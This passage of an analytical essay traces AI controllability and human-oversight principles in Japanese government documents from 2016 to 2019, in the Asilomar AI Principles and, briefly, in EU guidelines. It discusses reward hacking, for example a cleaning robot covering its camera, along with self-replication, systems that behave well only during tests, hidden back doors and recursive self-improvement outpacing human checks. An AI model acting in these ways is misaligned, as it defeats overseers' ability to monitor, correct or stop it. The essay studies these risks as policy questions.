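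The principle also narrowed, from controlling the AI network system in April 2016 to controlling AI systems in July 2017. This suits the developers it addresses, who can put an off switch in their own robots but cannot switch off everyone else's. But the study group had found in 2016 that failures can spread from one system to the next, and developers who attend only to their own systems will not prevent that. The Conference noted elsewhere in the summary that systems with competing purposes would have to negotiate with each other. It did not make anyone responsible for controlling the network as a whole.

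During a second consultation in June and July, a commenter suggested renaming controllability the "principle of risk assessment", since the name did not match the content. The Conference disagreed, replying that its explanation of the principle also covered supervision, such as monitoring and warnings, and responses, such as stopping a system, disconnecting it from the network and repairing it. The reply was fair about the topics covered, but the commenter had a point, because readers will expect "controllability" to mean that people can control the system, and the draft no longer called for that.

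The summary's list of future tasks includes research into technology that would let AI monitor, warn, stop, disconnect or repair other AI. The drafters therefore counted "trustworthy AI" among the possible supervisors while the methods for building it were still a research topic.

### "Cannot" and "must"

Besides pressure from business, a dispute between computer scientists and legal scholars probably contributed to the weak wording. A drafter told Wright that the computer scientists said people would not be able to control future AI, while the legal scholars said people must control it. The drafters responded by avoiding anything that read like a legal code.

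This is one person's memory, from an interview four or five years later, and the ministry's papers only partly support it. Kuze, a member from IBM Japan, did say in November 2016 that it was difficult to ensure transparency and controllability with certainty, but he added that the group had to do something. Nobody in the issue paper's selection of remarks claimed that future AI would be beyond control, and the technical members made most of the proposals for controlling it. The sharper disagreement may have come up in discussions the paper does not record, or the drafter may have simplified it in retrospect.

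The two sides also did not directly contradict each other, since "people will not be able to control future AI" is a forecast and "people must control it" is a demand. The demand has a clear legal purpose. Hirano, who chaired the subcommittee and had written on robot law, feared that autonomous AI would cause accidents its designers could not have foreseen, and that nobody would then be responsible. Ohya, a legal philosopher, thought the principles should serve to prevent this gap in liability. A court can close such a gap without anyone controlling the machine, for instance by making the manufacturer compensate the victims of a robot accident. Compensation would not help after a disaster too large for any manufacturer to pay for.

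If both sides were right, it would follow that people must not build AI they cannot control, but neither the issue paper nor the July summary contains this conclusion. Hori had told the Conference that attempts to suppress AI research would fail, as attempts to suppress cryptography had, and that openness should probably come first. If he was right, a ban would not stop knowledge from spreading, but a government could still keep a particular system off public networks.

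A computer scientist could accept "pay attention to controllability" as a request to do what is possible, and a lawyer could read it as confirming that control remains the developer's responsibility. But the wording did not resolve their disagreement, and the principle gives no guidance in the one case where the two sides would have given different advice, which is when developers doubt they can control a useful system.

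### Products and systems more capable than their overseers

The drafts used the word "controllability" for two problems. One is control of a product, such as a delivery robot or a loan-scoring program. Its makers know what it should do, they can usually recognise a failure, and the product does not work against them when they try to switch it off. The other is control of a system more capable than its overseers, who may have none of these advantages.

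The principle covers both specialised AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the second consultation, a commenter asked the Conference to leave out AGI, arguing that it was far off with no clear date and that including it might restrict the freedom of research. The Conference replied that it was thinking mainly of the specialised AI already in use but would not explicitly exclude AGI. It said that the technology was developing quickly and in uncertain directions, that experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and that many saw no sharp line between specialised and general AI. It added that the guidelines were non-binding and that other groups in Japan and abroad were including AGI in their discussions. Its only concession was a sentence calling for continued debate about the definition of AI.

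These are good reasons, and the best is probably that no line separates specialised from general AI. An exemption for AGI would have left developers to decide when their own product was general enough to be exempt. Preferred Networks (2018), a Japanese AI company, later took the opposite view and warned against applying a discussion of one type of AI to another.

But the Conference's definition also has a gap. It counts software as AI if learning changes the software's output or program during use. Read strictly, this might exclude a very capable system that finished learning before release.

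The Conference also considered risks other than faulty products. Another commenter wanted rules that AI must remain a tool, must not carry weapons and must not be able to copy itself. The Conference did not adopt the bans, but replied that it had written its explanation of controllability with several risks in mind: reward hacking, unintended behaviour after learning, and AI that becomes uncontrollable by replicating itself. In 2017 the ministry's experts thus named self-replication as a route to loss of control, which the 2016 scenarios had left out, but they did not estimate how likely it was or how much damage it could do.

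The measures they recommended fit products much better. Testing in advance works if a system behaves in the test as it will later. That is a safe assumption for a lift, but a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Monitoring works if the overseers can judge what they see. An engineer who sees a warehouse robot drive into a shelf knows something is wrong, but she may not know whether a thousand lines of code from a better programmer contain a back door. Disconnecting a system works if no copy of it exists elsewhere.

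Supervision by trustworthy AI is the only measure that could keep up with more capable systems. A less capable AI can sometimes supervise a more capable one, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Where checking is just as hard, the supervisor would have to be about as capable as the system itself, and people would then have to establish that they could trust the supervisor. The July summary gives no criterion for that trust, and it does not answer the December 2016 question about AI that improves itself or builds other AI.

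The phrase about what is "reasonable and possible" given the technology makes matters worse, because it weakens the requirement as the danger grows. It requires a lot of a delivery robot, since a working off switch is cheap and well understood, but very little of a system that nobody knows how to stop, since very little is possible.

In the December wording, developers were to ensure control before anyone used the system, which implied that they would not release a system that failed in the laboratory. Under the July 2017 wording, however, a developer could find that nobody could reliably stop its system, tell users so, and still release it without departing from the controllability principle.

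## Machine autonomy and human decision in the Japanese documents of 2018 and 2019

The controllability principle of 2017 concerned whether developers' systems could be supervised and stopped. In 2018 and 2019 Japanese officials turned to users and society as a whole, and mostly discussed who should make the decisions when people work with AI. The Cabinet Office's Social Principles and the communications ministry's principles for using AI both assign those decisions to people, and neither set includes a controllability principle.

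### AI as a complex system and a tool

The Cabinet Office declined to define AI in the Social Principles. It quoted two existing definitions, found both vague, and decided to treat AI as "highly complex information systems in general" because companies seldom use AI alone and usually build it into a larger system. The wording developed from a comment by Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, according to the minutes of the council's October 2018 meeting. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair and head of Sony's computer science laboratory, later added that a narrower definition would lead to fruitless arguments about which products counted as AI.

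Many people who commented on the published draft found this definition too broad. Hiroshi Nakagawa, a computer scientist at the research institute RIKEN, recalled in February 2019 that some members had wanted one that fitted current AI. The council preferred a wider one because nobody knew how AI would develop.

The wide definition would cover AGI if anyone built it, which is an advantage over a list of existing techniques. But it leaves out autonomy, the feature that makes control difficult. A payroll system can be highly complex without choosing anything for itself. In December 2018, Nakagawa pointed out that the engineers' association IEEE wrote of "autonomous" and "intelligent" systems, and suggested that the council consider including these ideas. The Cabinet Office did not include them in its definition, so its principles apply in the same way to a payroll system and to a system that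 plans and acts for weeks without supervision.

At the same meeting, Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether the principles were meant for next year or for ten years' time. Sudoh, the council's chair, answered that they were for the present and the next few years, and that the government would revise them as AI changed. This is probably the simplest explanation for why the text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Sudoh did know of more distant forecasts, however. In November he had told members to bear in mind Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, which he summarised as predicting the end of our present idea of what a human being is.

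The Social Principles twice call AI a "tool". The Cabinet Office accepted that people might hand complex processes over to machines "to some extent", but it wanted people to set the objectives by answering the question "What are we using AI for?"

That works for a calculator but less well for a system that has to work out how to reach a goal. A cleaning robot, for example, might cover its camera so that it detects no dirt. The ministry's experts had discussed this problem in 2016. In the Social Principles, the Cabinet Office addressed only people's choice of goals, not whether AI would pursue them as intended.

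### What people have to decide

The draft rule the council discussed in November 2018 was stricter than the one it published. Under the draft, people would judge AI's proposals and inferences for themselves. Nakagawa doubted that ordinary users could do this. Ohya, a legal philosopher, agreed that a specialist who checks an AI's reading of an X-ray is judging it, while a layperson can only accept or reject it. He still wanted the person to bear the responsibility, because AI could not.

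Kitano objected on more basic grounds that a self-driving car makes decisions continuously and would be far more dangerous if someone had to approve every turn and use of the brake. People also adopt AI because it often judges better than they do, so a rule that people always make the final decision might protect human dignity but cause more accidents.

Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan had watched his company's staff change how they supervised AI. At first they checked every decision it made about a contract. On simple contracts the AI became more accurate than the staff, so they stopped checking individual cases and reviewed the algorithm instead.

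Ohya saw two solutions. Lawmakers could make AI a legal person, with its own property to pay for damage. Or the council could widen the meaning of "judgment" to include the decision to use AI. In a fully self-driving car, the passenger decides to get in and the operator decides to offer the service, and both would bear some responsibility. Maruyama preferred the second solution and suggested that the rule refer to the use of AI instead of its proposals and inferences. In the final text, people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it".

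So the rule allows an AI system a great deal of autonomy, without requiring anyone to approve its actions, as long as a person chose to use it. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility but a weak safeguard against loss of control, because the person chooses before anything goes wrong. Kitano assumed that a passenger would also have the right to withdraw from the arrangement. The Cabinet Office did not include that right, which would in any case be of little use in a car the passenger cannot stop.

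During the public consultation, JEITA, which represents electronics manufacturers, asked for room for people to intervene where appropriate, depending on how mature the technology was and how much it affected society. The council's secretariat responded in February 2019 with a possible clause on designing systems so that people could intervene and make judgments. The published principles contain no such clause.

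Several other passages about people's power over AI also changed:

| Draft | Wording in the draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Do not develop AI technology that harms people | No equivalent |
| November 2018 | People judge AI's proposals and inferences | People decide how to use AI |
| December 2018 | People should not be dependent on AI or ruled by it | People should not depend on AI too much, and nobody should use it to control behaviour |
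| February 2019 | Design systems so that people can intervene | No equivalent |

### Dependence, and who does the controlling

The December change made people, rather than AI, the source of the danger. In the draft, the danger was that AI would rule over people, the same fear that the ministry's study group had tried to answer in 2016. In the final version, the Cabinet Office warned against a society that uses AI "to control human behavior" in an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience. An employer might do this by letting software dictate every movement of the warehouse staff. A second passage, in the human-centric principle, warns against using AI to manipulate other people's decisions.

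Both are real dangers, and the new wording probably describes the AI of 2019 better. But it removed the text's only reference to AI itself gaining power over people. The December minutes don't record an objection to that idea. Kitano had complained that the passage on dignity opened with a danger, and had asked for a more positive tone. The final version still opened with a danger, though a different one.

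Nakagawa had the word "excessively" added to the qualification about dependence because it was impossible to avoid all dependence on AI. A month earlier he had argued that people's data environment was becoming too complex for human intelligence alone, and had described AI agents that would deal with the outside world on a person's behalf throughout life. Such an agent would have a lot of machine autonomy but might still increase its owner's personal autonomy, for instance by refusing data requests the owner would never have noticed.

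The Cabinet Office did not explain when dependence becomes excessive. One possible test is whether people could manage if the AI stopped working. A town that can return to paper forms for a week depends on AI less than one whose clerks no longer know the rules. In December, Maruyama asked for a related statement that society must be able to keep going if the information systems it relies on fail. In the published text, the principle on security comes closest to this.

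### The security principle

The Cabinet Office began this principle by stating that automation makes many social systems safer. It then warned that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, "at least within the scope of currently available technologies".

The council had argued over how strong this warning should be. After someone objected in the consultation to an absolute statement that AI could not always cope, the secretariat softened it. Tomoyuki Higuchi, who headed the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, opposed the change in February 2019 because he feared that people who ignored AI's flaws or trusted it blindly would use it for tasks beyond its abilities. Kitano agreed that the council might go back to the original meaning, and the final text kept the warning.

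It is a warning about AI that is not capable enough, such as a car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry or a camera that an attacker fools with a sticker. Better AI should make fewer such mistakes, so the phrase about current technologies suggests that progress may solve the problem. The warning doesn't cover risks that grow as AI improves, such as a system that becomes good enough at programming to get around its own restrictions.

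The Cabinet Office was more open-ended about research, calling for broad and deep work on assessing and reducing the risks of AI, "from immediate measures to deep essential understanding". "Deep essential understanding" could include research into why AI systems behave as they do, including systems more capable than people. A scientist could cite this passage in support of work on long-term safety more easily than any other in the document. But the Cabinet Office assigned this research, like risk management, to "society" in general, and gave no budget or list of topics.

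Its last requirement was that society must not rely on only one or a few specific types of AI. If every hospital in a region uses the same triage software, one fault affects all of their patients at once. An individual had warned the council in writing that identical systems reacting at the same moment could throw society into confusion, and that automated AI could set off destructive chains of events. The secretariat thought the draft already covered these points but was willing to consider adding "security by design". Nakagawa found that phrase too narrow and thought the idea was closer to "safety by design", but the final text includes neither phrase.

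Using a variety of systems is a good protection against a shared fault, but it helps less if the systems learned from the same data or are connected so that a failure in one can make the others fail.

### AI as the remedy for threats to survival

The Social Principles begin with environmental and economic threats to human survival and present AI as the remedy. Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, expressed the idea behind this in November 2018. He had been reading *Collapse*, Jared Diamond's book about societies that destroyed themselves, and concluded that people with good intentions had often brought about their own ruin. He wanted the council to present AI as a means of preventing such ruin, and to include people living three centuries from now in its idea of "human-centred".

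Sudoh agreed that AI could help people see past the limits of their own reasoning. Neither man applied the lesson to AI itself, although it would seem to be a natural example of a powerful technology built with good intentions. The council was willing to think about human survival over centuries, at least briefly, but it treated AI as a matter for the next few years.

### Human intervention in the rules for users

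Meanwhile, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was writing principles for AI users, among whom it included companies that provide AI services. Its expert conference published ten draft principles in July 2018, and slides on the ministry's *報告書2018* (2018) summarise them. Under the first, on proper utilization, users should try to use AI within a proper scope, with a suitable division of roles between people and AI.

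The ministry had derived the principles from a list of problems, and human intervention came under the division of roles, a heading that covered the involvement of human judgment and cooperation among the people concerned. The ministry left for later study how doctors, lawyers and accountants should share their work with AI. Human intervention in this sense is a way of organising work, and an emergency stop is only a small part of it.

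Other principles come closer to addressing emergencies. Where AI could injure someone, as in medicine or self-driving cars, the ministry suggested that users inspect, repair and update it as necessary and decide beforehand what they would do after an accident. It also asked users to remember that connecting AI systems can create or amplify risks. The ministry left open whether it was fair to expect users to watch for AI that manipulates their decisions or makes them too dependent.

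The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still listed "controllability and transparency" among its basic ideas for the future society, but only transparency became one of the ten principles for users. The ministry may have thought that control was a matter for developers, since it referred readers to the 2017 draft on development. Users also need some control, however. A developer can build a stop button into a hospital's system, for example, but only the hospital can make sure that nurses know where it is and are allowed to press it.

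The final AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 have a similar list. According to *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, the principle of proper utilization includes "the possibility of human intervention where appropriate", and each of the ten principles comes with voluntary measures. The guidelines therefore do not require human intervention in all cases, and its value depends on how users interpret "appropriate".

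The council's own examples show how much room this leaves. A bank usually has time to let an employee review a refused loan, but there is no time to review a car's decision to brake. Accuracy is a harder criterion, because a system that is better on average can still make rare mistakes that a person would notice at once. Urakawa's insurer had good grounds to stop checking simple contracts once the AI outperformed its staff, but staff who no longer see individual cases will miss such mistakes.

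Being able to intervene in one decision is also different from being able to stop the system. The bank might be able to overturn any loan decision but unable to switch off the software without closing its branches.

### The principle against military AI

The council talked directly about machines escaping human control only when it discussed military AI. Noriko Kondo, who ran a study group on technology for older people, raised the subject near the end of the November 2018 meeting, when she asked whether the passage on sustainability should include the goal of a peaceful society without war. Sudoh called this an extremely important question and asked for opinions. He noted that China had openly included military uses in its AI policy and that France had set up an agency for military innovation.

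Ataka opposed making a statement. He argued that anyone who wanted to attack would do so whatever Japan wrote, so a statement would constrain only Japan, and diplomacy or physical deterrence would work better. Sudoh agreed that Japan might bind itself while a huge state did as it pleased. Kondo answered that this was a very male way of thinking, and that a new technology ought to open up new possibilities. Sudoh left the matter pending.

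Nakagawa then described a more modest position from the IEEE's work on ethical design, where people agreed only that nobody should build AI weapons that humans cannot control. Nobody could take responsibility for such weapons, he said, and they might cause an accidental clash between countries. He considered everything beyond that to be politics. Sudoh again left the matter pending. He explained that he and Kitano had to win agreement abroad, and that it was very risky to bring the G20 an item on which countries could not agree.

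Kitano added that some researchers expected AI weapons to harm fewer civilians because they would be more accurate, and he thought this argument was very hard to refute. He preferred to leave military questions to disarmament talks. The December minutes contain no further discussion of the subject, and the published principles do not mention it.

The council member whom Wright interviewed remembered this somewhat differently, as a debate about a "uniquely Japanese" principle in line with Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. The principle would have explicitly prohibited developing or using AI for military purposes, for example in autonomous weapons. Most of the other members hesitated because it was "really scary to write that kind of thing in an official Japanese document". The interviewee called the outcome a balancing act that kept the principles acceptable to both the United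 States and China.

The November minutes support the main point that the council gave up the idea for the sake of international agreement. They contain no reference to Article 9 and no draft of a ban. Members may have discussed these elsewhere, perhaps while exchanging drafts by e-mail, or the interviewee may have remembered Kondo's suggestion as more definite than it was.

The council's reasons are stronger against a complete ban than against the position Nakagawa described. If countries already agreed that people must be able to control AI weapons, including that requirement would not have endangered a consensus. Kitano's point about accuracy is not an objection to the requirement either, because an accurate weapon can still be impossible to call back. Ataka's worry about limiting Japan's options would apply only if Japan wanted weapons it could not control.

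Language of this kind had some international support. According to Fukui's *自立型致死性兵器システム(LAWS)を巡る国際的規制の現状と課題*, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons included human responsibility among its possible guiding principles in 2018, on the grounds that accountability cannot pass to a machine. This is weaker than a demand for control, since a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop. It does show that Kitano was right that another forum existed. But by leaving the subject to that forum, the council gave up its best opportunity to put human control of autonomous machines into a Japanese government text.

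### Whether control was absorbed or lost

On a generous reading, the Japanese drafters left controllability to the ministry's earlier work rather than abandoning it. Hirano, who had chaired the ministry's subcommittee on development principles, told the council in November 2018 that the ministry's experts had already spent a year or two on principles for developing and using AI. He advised the council to refer to that work and concentrate on society, the new topic, and Kitano agreed. The human-centric principle then covered matters that the 2017 draft had mostly left to others, including education, responsibility and the choice of what to use AI for.

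The published text only partly supports this. The December draft gave six examples of principles for developers and operators, but the final version gives none. The Cabinet Office also did not mention the ministry's guidelines when it left developers and operators to write their own principles. Someone who read only the Social Principles would not learn that Japan had a controllability principle.

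Human decision also can't replace controllability, because the two protect people at different times. A city could conscientiously follow the Social Principles when handing its traffic lights over to AI by holding a public debate, training its staff, deciding for itself what the system is for and buying from several suppliers. If the operators discovered a year later that they couldn't override the lights, they could use the rule about deciding how to use AI to hold someone responsible, but it wouldn't help them get traffic moving again.

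The generous reading is therefore probably right about the documents' intent but wrong about the result. The documents preserve human choice over whether and why to use AI, but leave the ability to stop it to the ministry's weaker 2017 draft.

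## Control and long-term risk in the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles cover several ideas that Japanese officials mostly kept out of their own principles, including superintelligence, existential risk and AI that improves itself. But the Asilomar text gives each idea only a sentence and does not mention monitoring or off switches.

### From a survey to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute held the conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had discussed safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, describes the 2017 conference as a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. More than a hundred invited people attended, including AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers.

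The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers drafted the principles. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI, condensed the overlapping ones into a list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added new principles and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of the attendees.

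Such a high threshold favours uncontroversial wording. When Ariel Conn interviewed signatories for the institute, the computer scientist Dan Weld responded to the principle on risks with "How could I disagree?" (*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn, 2017). He endorsed it but was uneasy because he thought it implied that AI was quite likely to threaten humanity's existence. In a group of a hundred, eleven objectors could have blocked a more specific version. The institute's account does not list the versions that failed.

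More than 800 people signed the principles within weeks, according to GeekWire, including Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The number of signatories later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. The institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the principles as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

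### Eight principles on control and long-term risk

Eight of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern control or long-term risk:

| Principle | What people should do | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment (10) | Design highly autonomous AI whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values | Not named; presumably designers |
| Human control (16) | Choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI | "Humans" |
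| Non-subversion (17) | Use the power of advanced AI to support civic life, not undermine it | Not named; presumably whoever controls the AI |
| Capability caution (19) | Avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become | "We" |
| Importance (20) | Give advanced AI as much care and money as the change it may bring deserves | Not named |
| Risks (21) | Plan for risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact | Not named |
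| Recursive self-improvement (22) | Strictly control AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself | Not named; presumably designers |
| Common good (23) | Develop superintelligence only for all humanity | Not named |

Most of these principles do not specify both who should act and what they should do. The participants were more specific in the principle on avoiding races, which they addressed to "teams developing AI systems". They wrote "should" in most of the principles and the stronger "must" in those on risks and self-improvement, whereas the Japanese drafters in 2017 used the weaker terms "strive" and "desirable".

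The argument for value alignment is that a machine may do what people told it to do instead of what they wanted. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found the word "assured" in the value alignment principle too strong and preferred a promise to do one's best, but the word stayed in the text.

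The human control principle resembles the Cabinet Office's later rule that people decide how to use AI. In Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said he wasn't sure what would violate the Asilomar principle, since people build AI and in some sense delegate every decision it makes. He took the principle to mean that people should delegate consciously. The operator of a walking robot, for instance, can leave each footstep to the machine.

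Greene thought this would become much harder with open-ended tasks. An employee asked to solve a problem already knows that he must not kill anyone or spend all the company's money on it. An AI system might not know this, and its owner cannot list every such condition in advance.

The principle also does not cover taking back a decision. None of the 23 principles mentions stopping or disconnecting a system, so the Japanese draft that came out six months later is more useful to an engineer who wants practical advice on controlling a robot.

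The non-subversion and common good principles both concern the people who control AI. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin recalled hearing at the conference that people could still abuse AI even if it were perfect. For example, a government could use an obedient superintelligence to rig every election. Lin called the common good principle perhaps the most ambitious of all and doubted that people could agree on whose ethics to follow. This principle is also the closest of the eight to a prohibition, because the word "only" rules out building superintelligence for a single company or state.

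### AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes a better version of itself, which then makes a still better one. Suppose a programming system takes twelve months to write a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months to write the next version, which needs three months, and so on. After 21 months, the newest version is eight times as fast as the original, and the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many versions follow.

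Real systems would slow down as they ran short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Improvements might also get harder to find. If each one took twice as much work as the last, every version would need twelve months and speed would double only once a year.

The fast case is a safety problem because engineers have less time to check each new version. In the example, the fifth version would finish its replacement in about three weeks. Tests of the first version might not reveal much about the fifth, and an error introduced in one version could pass to every later one.

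The same principle also covers self-replication, with the phrase "quality or quantity". A system that copies itself can be dangerous even if it never improves. If a program and all its copies each made one new copy a day, there would be more than a billion of them after a month, and switching off the original would not stop the others.

The Future of Life Institute later published articles on many of the principles, but its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists none devoted to self-improvement. One of the institute's founders argued in an interview (Future of Life Institute, 2017) that people usually learn to handle a technology from their mistakes, but might get only one chance with something as powerful as superhuman AI. This is a good reason to put controls in place before such a system runs, but the participants did not specify which measures would count as "strict".

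### Capability caution and the case for planning

Most of the longer-term principles depend on capability caution, which warns against assuming that AI will never greatly surpass humans. If that assumption were safe, superintelligence would be impossible, so there would be no need to decide whom it should serve, and rapid self-improvement would soon reach its limit. Without it, extreme outcomes remain possible, and the principle on risks requires planning for them in proportion to their expected impact.

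To conclude from the Capability Caution principle that superintelligence would be dangerous, one must also assume that people might fail to align or control it, or might misuse it. The Value Alignment, Human Control and Non-subversion principles would matter even without Capability Caution, since a system can do damage without being more capable than people.

In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where engineers prepare for the worst case. If AI turned out to be less capable than feared, he argued, "we will still be in great shape". This overlooks the harm that preparing can do. A bank loses little by using stronger encryption than it needs, but halting useful medical AI because of a danger that never comes would lead to deaths.

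Weld agreed that scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but he read the principle as suggesting that superhuman general AI was coming very soon. The wording does not support that reading, because it concerns how capable AI may become and gives no date. Conn overstated the principle when she explained it as assuming that AI's capabilities have no upper limit. The principle only declines to assume a limit, which is a weaker and more defensible position.

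The main argument for the importance principle is that advanced AI could change the world as much as agriculture or industry did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, objected in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) that the same principle would apply equally to the steam engine or social media. He was right that it isn't specific to AI, but it still applies.

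### Working out an expected impact

An event's expected impact is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The table compares faulty car software with AI that kills all eight billion people, using three guesses for the probability of extinction. The lowest guess is from Lin, who used it as an example of a tiny probability. All the other figures are invented.

| Event | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
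|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty car software | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extinction, lowest guess | 1 in 100 million | 8 billion | 80 |
| Extinction, middle guess | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Extinction, highest guess | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |

The car software deserves slightly more attention than extinction if the lowest guess is used, but extinction deserves 80,000 times as much as the car software if the highest is used. There is no record of past extinctions by AI to show which guess is best, so the result of the multiplication is only as reliable as the guess. The Asilomar Principles have no equivalent of the Japanese study group's "uncertain" rating for such cases.

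Lin worried that the huge numbers would "break the formula every time", so that any remote catastrophe would outweigh everything else. This does not happen here with his own figure, but it does if one also counts future generations. If extinction prevented a trillion people from ever living, a probability of one in 100 million would add 10,000 expected lost lives. The participants did not settle whether those people count. Lin also pointed out that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the damage or the product of the two.

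Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different objection. He told Conn that people should give a risk attention in proportion to how much good that attention would do. If a million dollars would halve the risk from the car software, it would save 50 expected lives. The same million spent on preventing extinction would save nobody if no one knew how to reduce that risk.

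The principle is therefore a reason to take existential risk seriously, but it does not determine how much a government should spend on it. The money is probably best spent first on research to narrow the range of guesses or to find out whether the risk can be reduced.

### Criticisms of the principles

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make the most thorough case against the principles. They find many of the principles vague, starting with the goal of creating "beneficial" instead of "undirected" intelligence, since people can direct a technology and still do harm with it. They also object that the participants never defined AI or specified what counts as a risk and for whom.

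Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial intelligence in many ways. He thought the important thing was for developers to consider the effects of their tools as well as their speed and power. This is a fair defence of a text meant to start a discussion, but it works poorly for the principle on self-improvement, because people have to agree on what "strict" means before the dangerous system exists.

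A second weakness is that developers can ignore the principles without penalty. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that developers lose nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties. Lin replied to this kind of criticism in Gizmodo with the example of the landmine treaty, which the United States had not joined but followed anyway because breaking such a strong norm would have been politically damaging. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a company might gain far more from superintelligence than an army gains from landmines. Lin himself told Conn that people would be "in for a rough ride" if norms were their main defence.

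Principles can become binding later. Blue and Hogan recount that the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 recommended ways to contain the organisms they created, and that by the next year the National Institutes of Health had included these in its guidelines for funding research. American laboratories that wanted public money then had a reason to comply. No comparable funder backed the AI participants, and the companies building the most powerful systems did not need one. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues more modestly that principles are useful as part of a practical framework but insufficient by themselves.

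Blue and Hogan also object to who wrote the principles. The institute invited many people with a financial interest in AI, while prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent, and the public had no say in the agenda. Aguirre answered that the organisers wanted a diverse group but also needed the knowledge of people who build AI. That knowledge justifies consulting developers, but not letting them approve the rules. The Japanese ministry deferred to business, but it did at least publish its drafts for comment.

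The charge that the principles distract from present harms is weaker. Only five of the 23 are in the section on longer-term issues, and others deal with privacy, judicial decisions and autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan believe that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, but the capability caution principle is only a warning against ruling it out. Weld made a better version of the complaint when he told Conn that an automated trading system had lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, a far more intelligent program, had not hurt anyone. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and what it had the power to do.

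### Self-improvement and company practice in late 2026

The principle of capability caution has held up well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). AI systems also often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who had assumed in 2017 that AI could not do original research would have planned badly. Weld expected narrow systems to surpass people long before general ones did, but many of the most impressive results now come from general-purpose models. These results make it much harder to assume a limit near human ability, which would make planning for superintelligence unnecessary,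 though they don't prove that AI has no upper limit.

The self-improvement principle now applies to real systems, but its wording fits them badly. It covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve", which suggests a program that rewrites itself. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of the research behind their next models, while employees still direct and review the work. A company could therefore argue that the principle does not apply because it never designed its programming assistant to improve itself. That would be a poor excuse, because the danger comes from capabilities growing faster than anyone can check them, which can happen even if a person approves each step.

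A company could accept the principle and still decide for itself which measures were strict enough. Yampolskiy, who signed it, now argues that no measures would be enough. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he compared lasting control of self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work without a single mistake through every round of improvement. His argument counts against a guarantee of safety, but not against measures that make failure less likely or less severe. Even with such measures, the remaining risk might be too high if the first serious failure could be fatal.

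The Future of Life Institute has moved towards prohibition. *Our Position on AI* (2024) describes the development of the most advanced AI as unsafe and unaccountable. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban goes well beyond the common good principle, which would allow superintelligence now if its developers served all humanity.

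Company leaders have been more willing to acknowledge the danger than to accept such a ban. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Futurism's *Steves Unite* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed the 2025 call for a ban. Neither had Musk, who had signed both the Asilomar Principles and the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

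## Human oversight and longer-term concerns in the EU ethics guidelines

The European Commission's experts wrote more practical questions about human oversight than the Cabinet Office or the Asilomar participants did. But they could not agree on long-term risk, and between December 2018 and April 2019 they moved AGI and artificial consciousness from the main text into a footnote. EU lawmakers later made human oversight compulsory for some systems. In 2025, loss of control reappeared as one of four risks in a code of practice for the most capable models.

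### Oversight as a requirement

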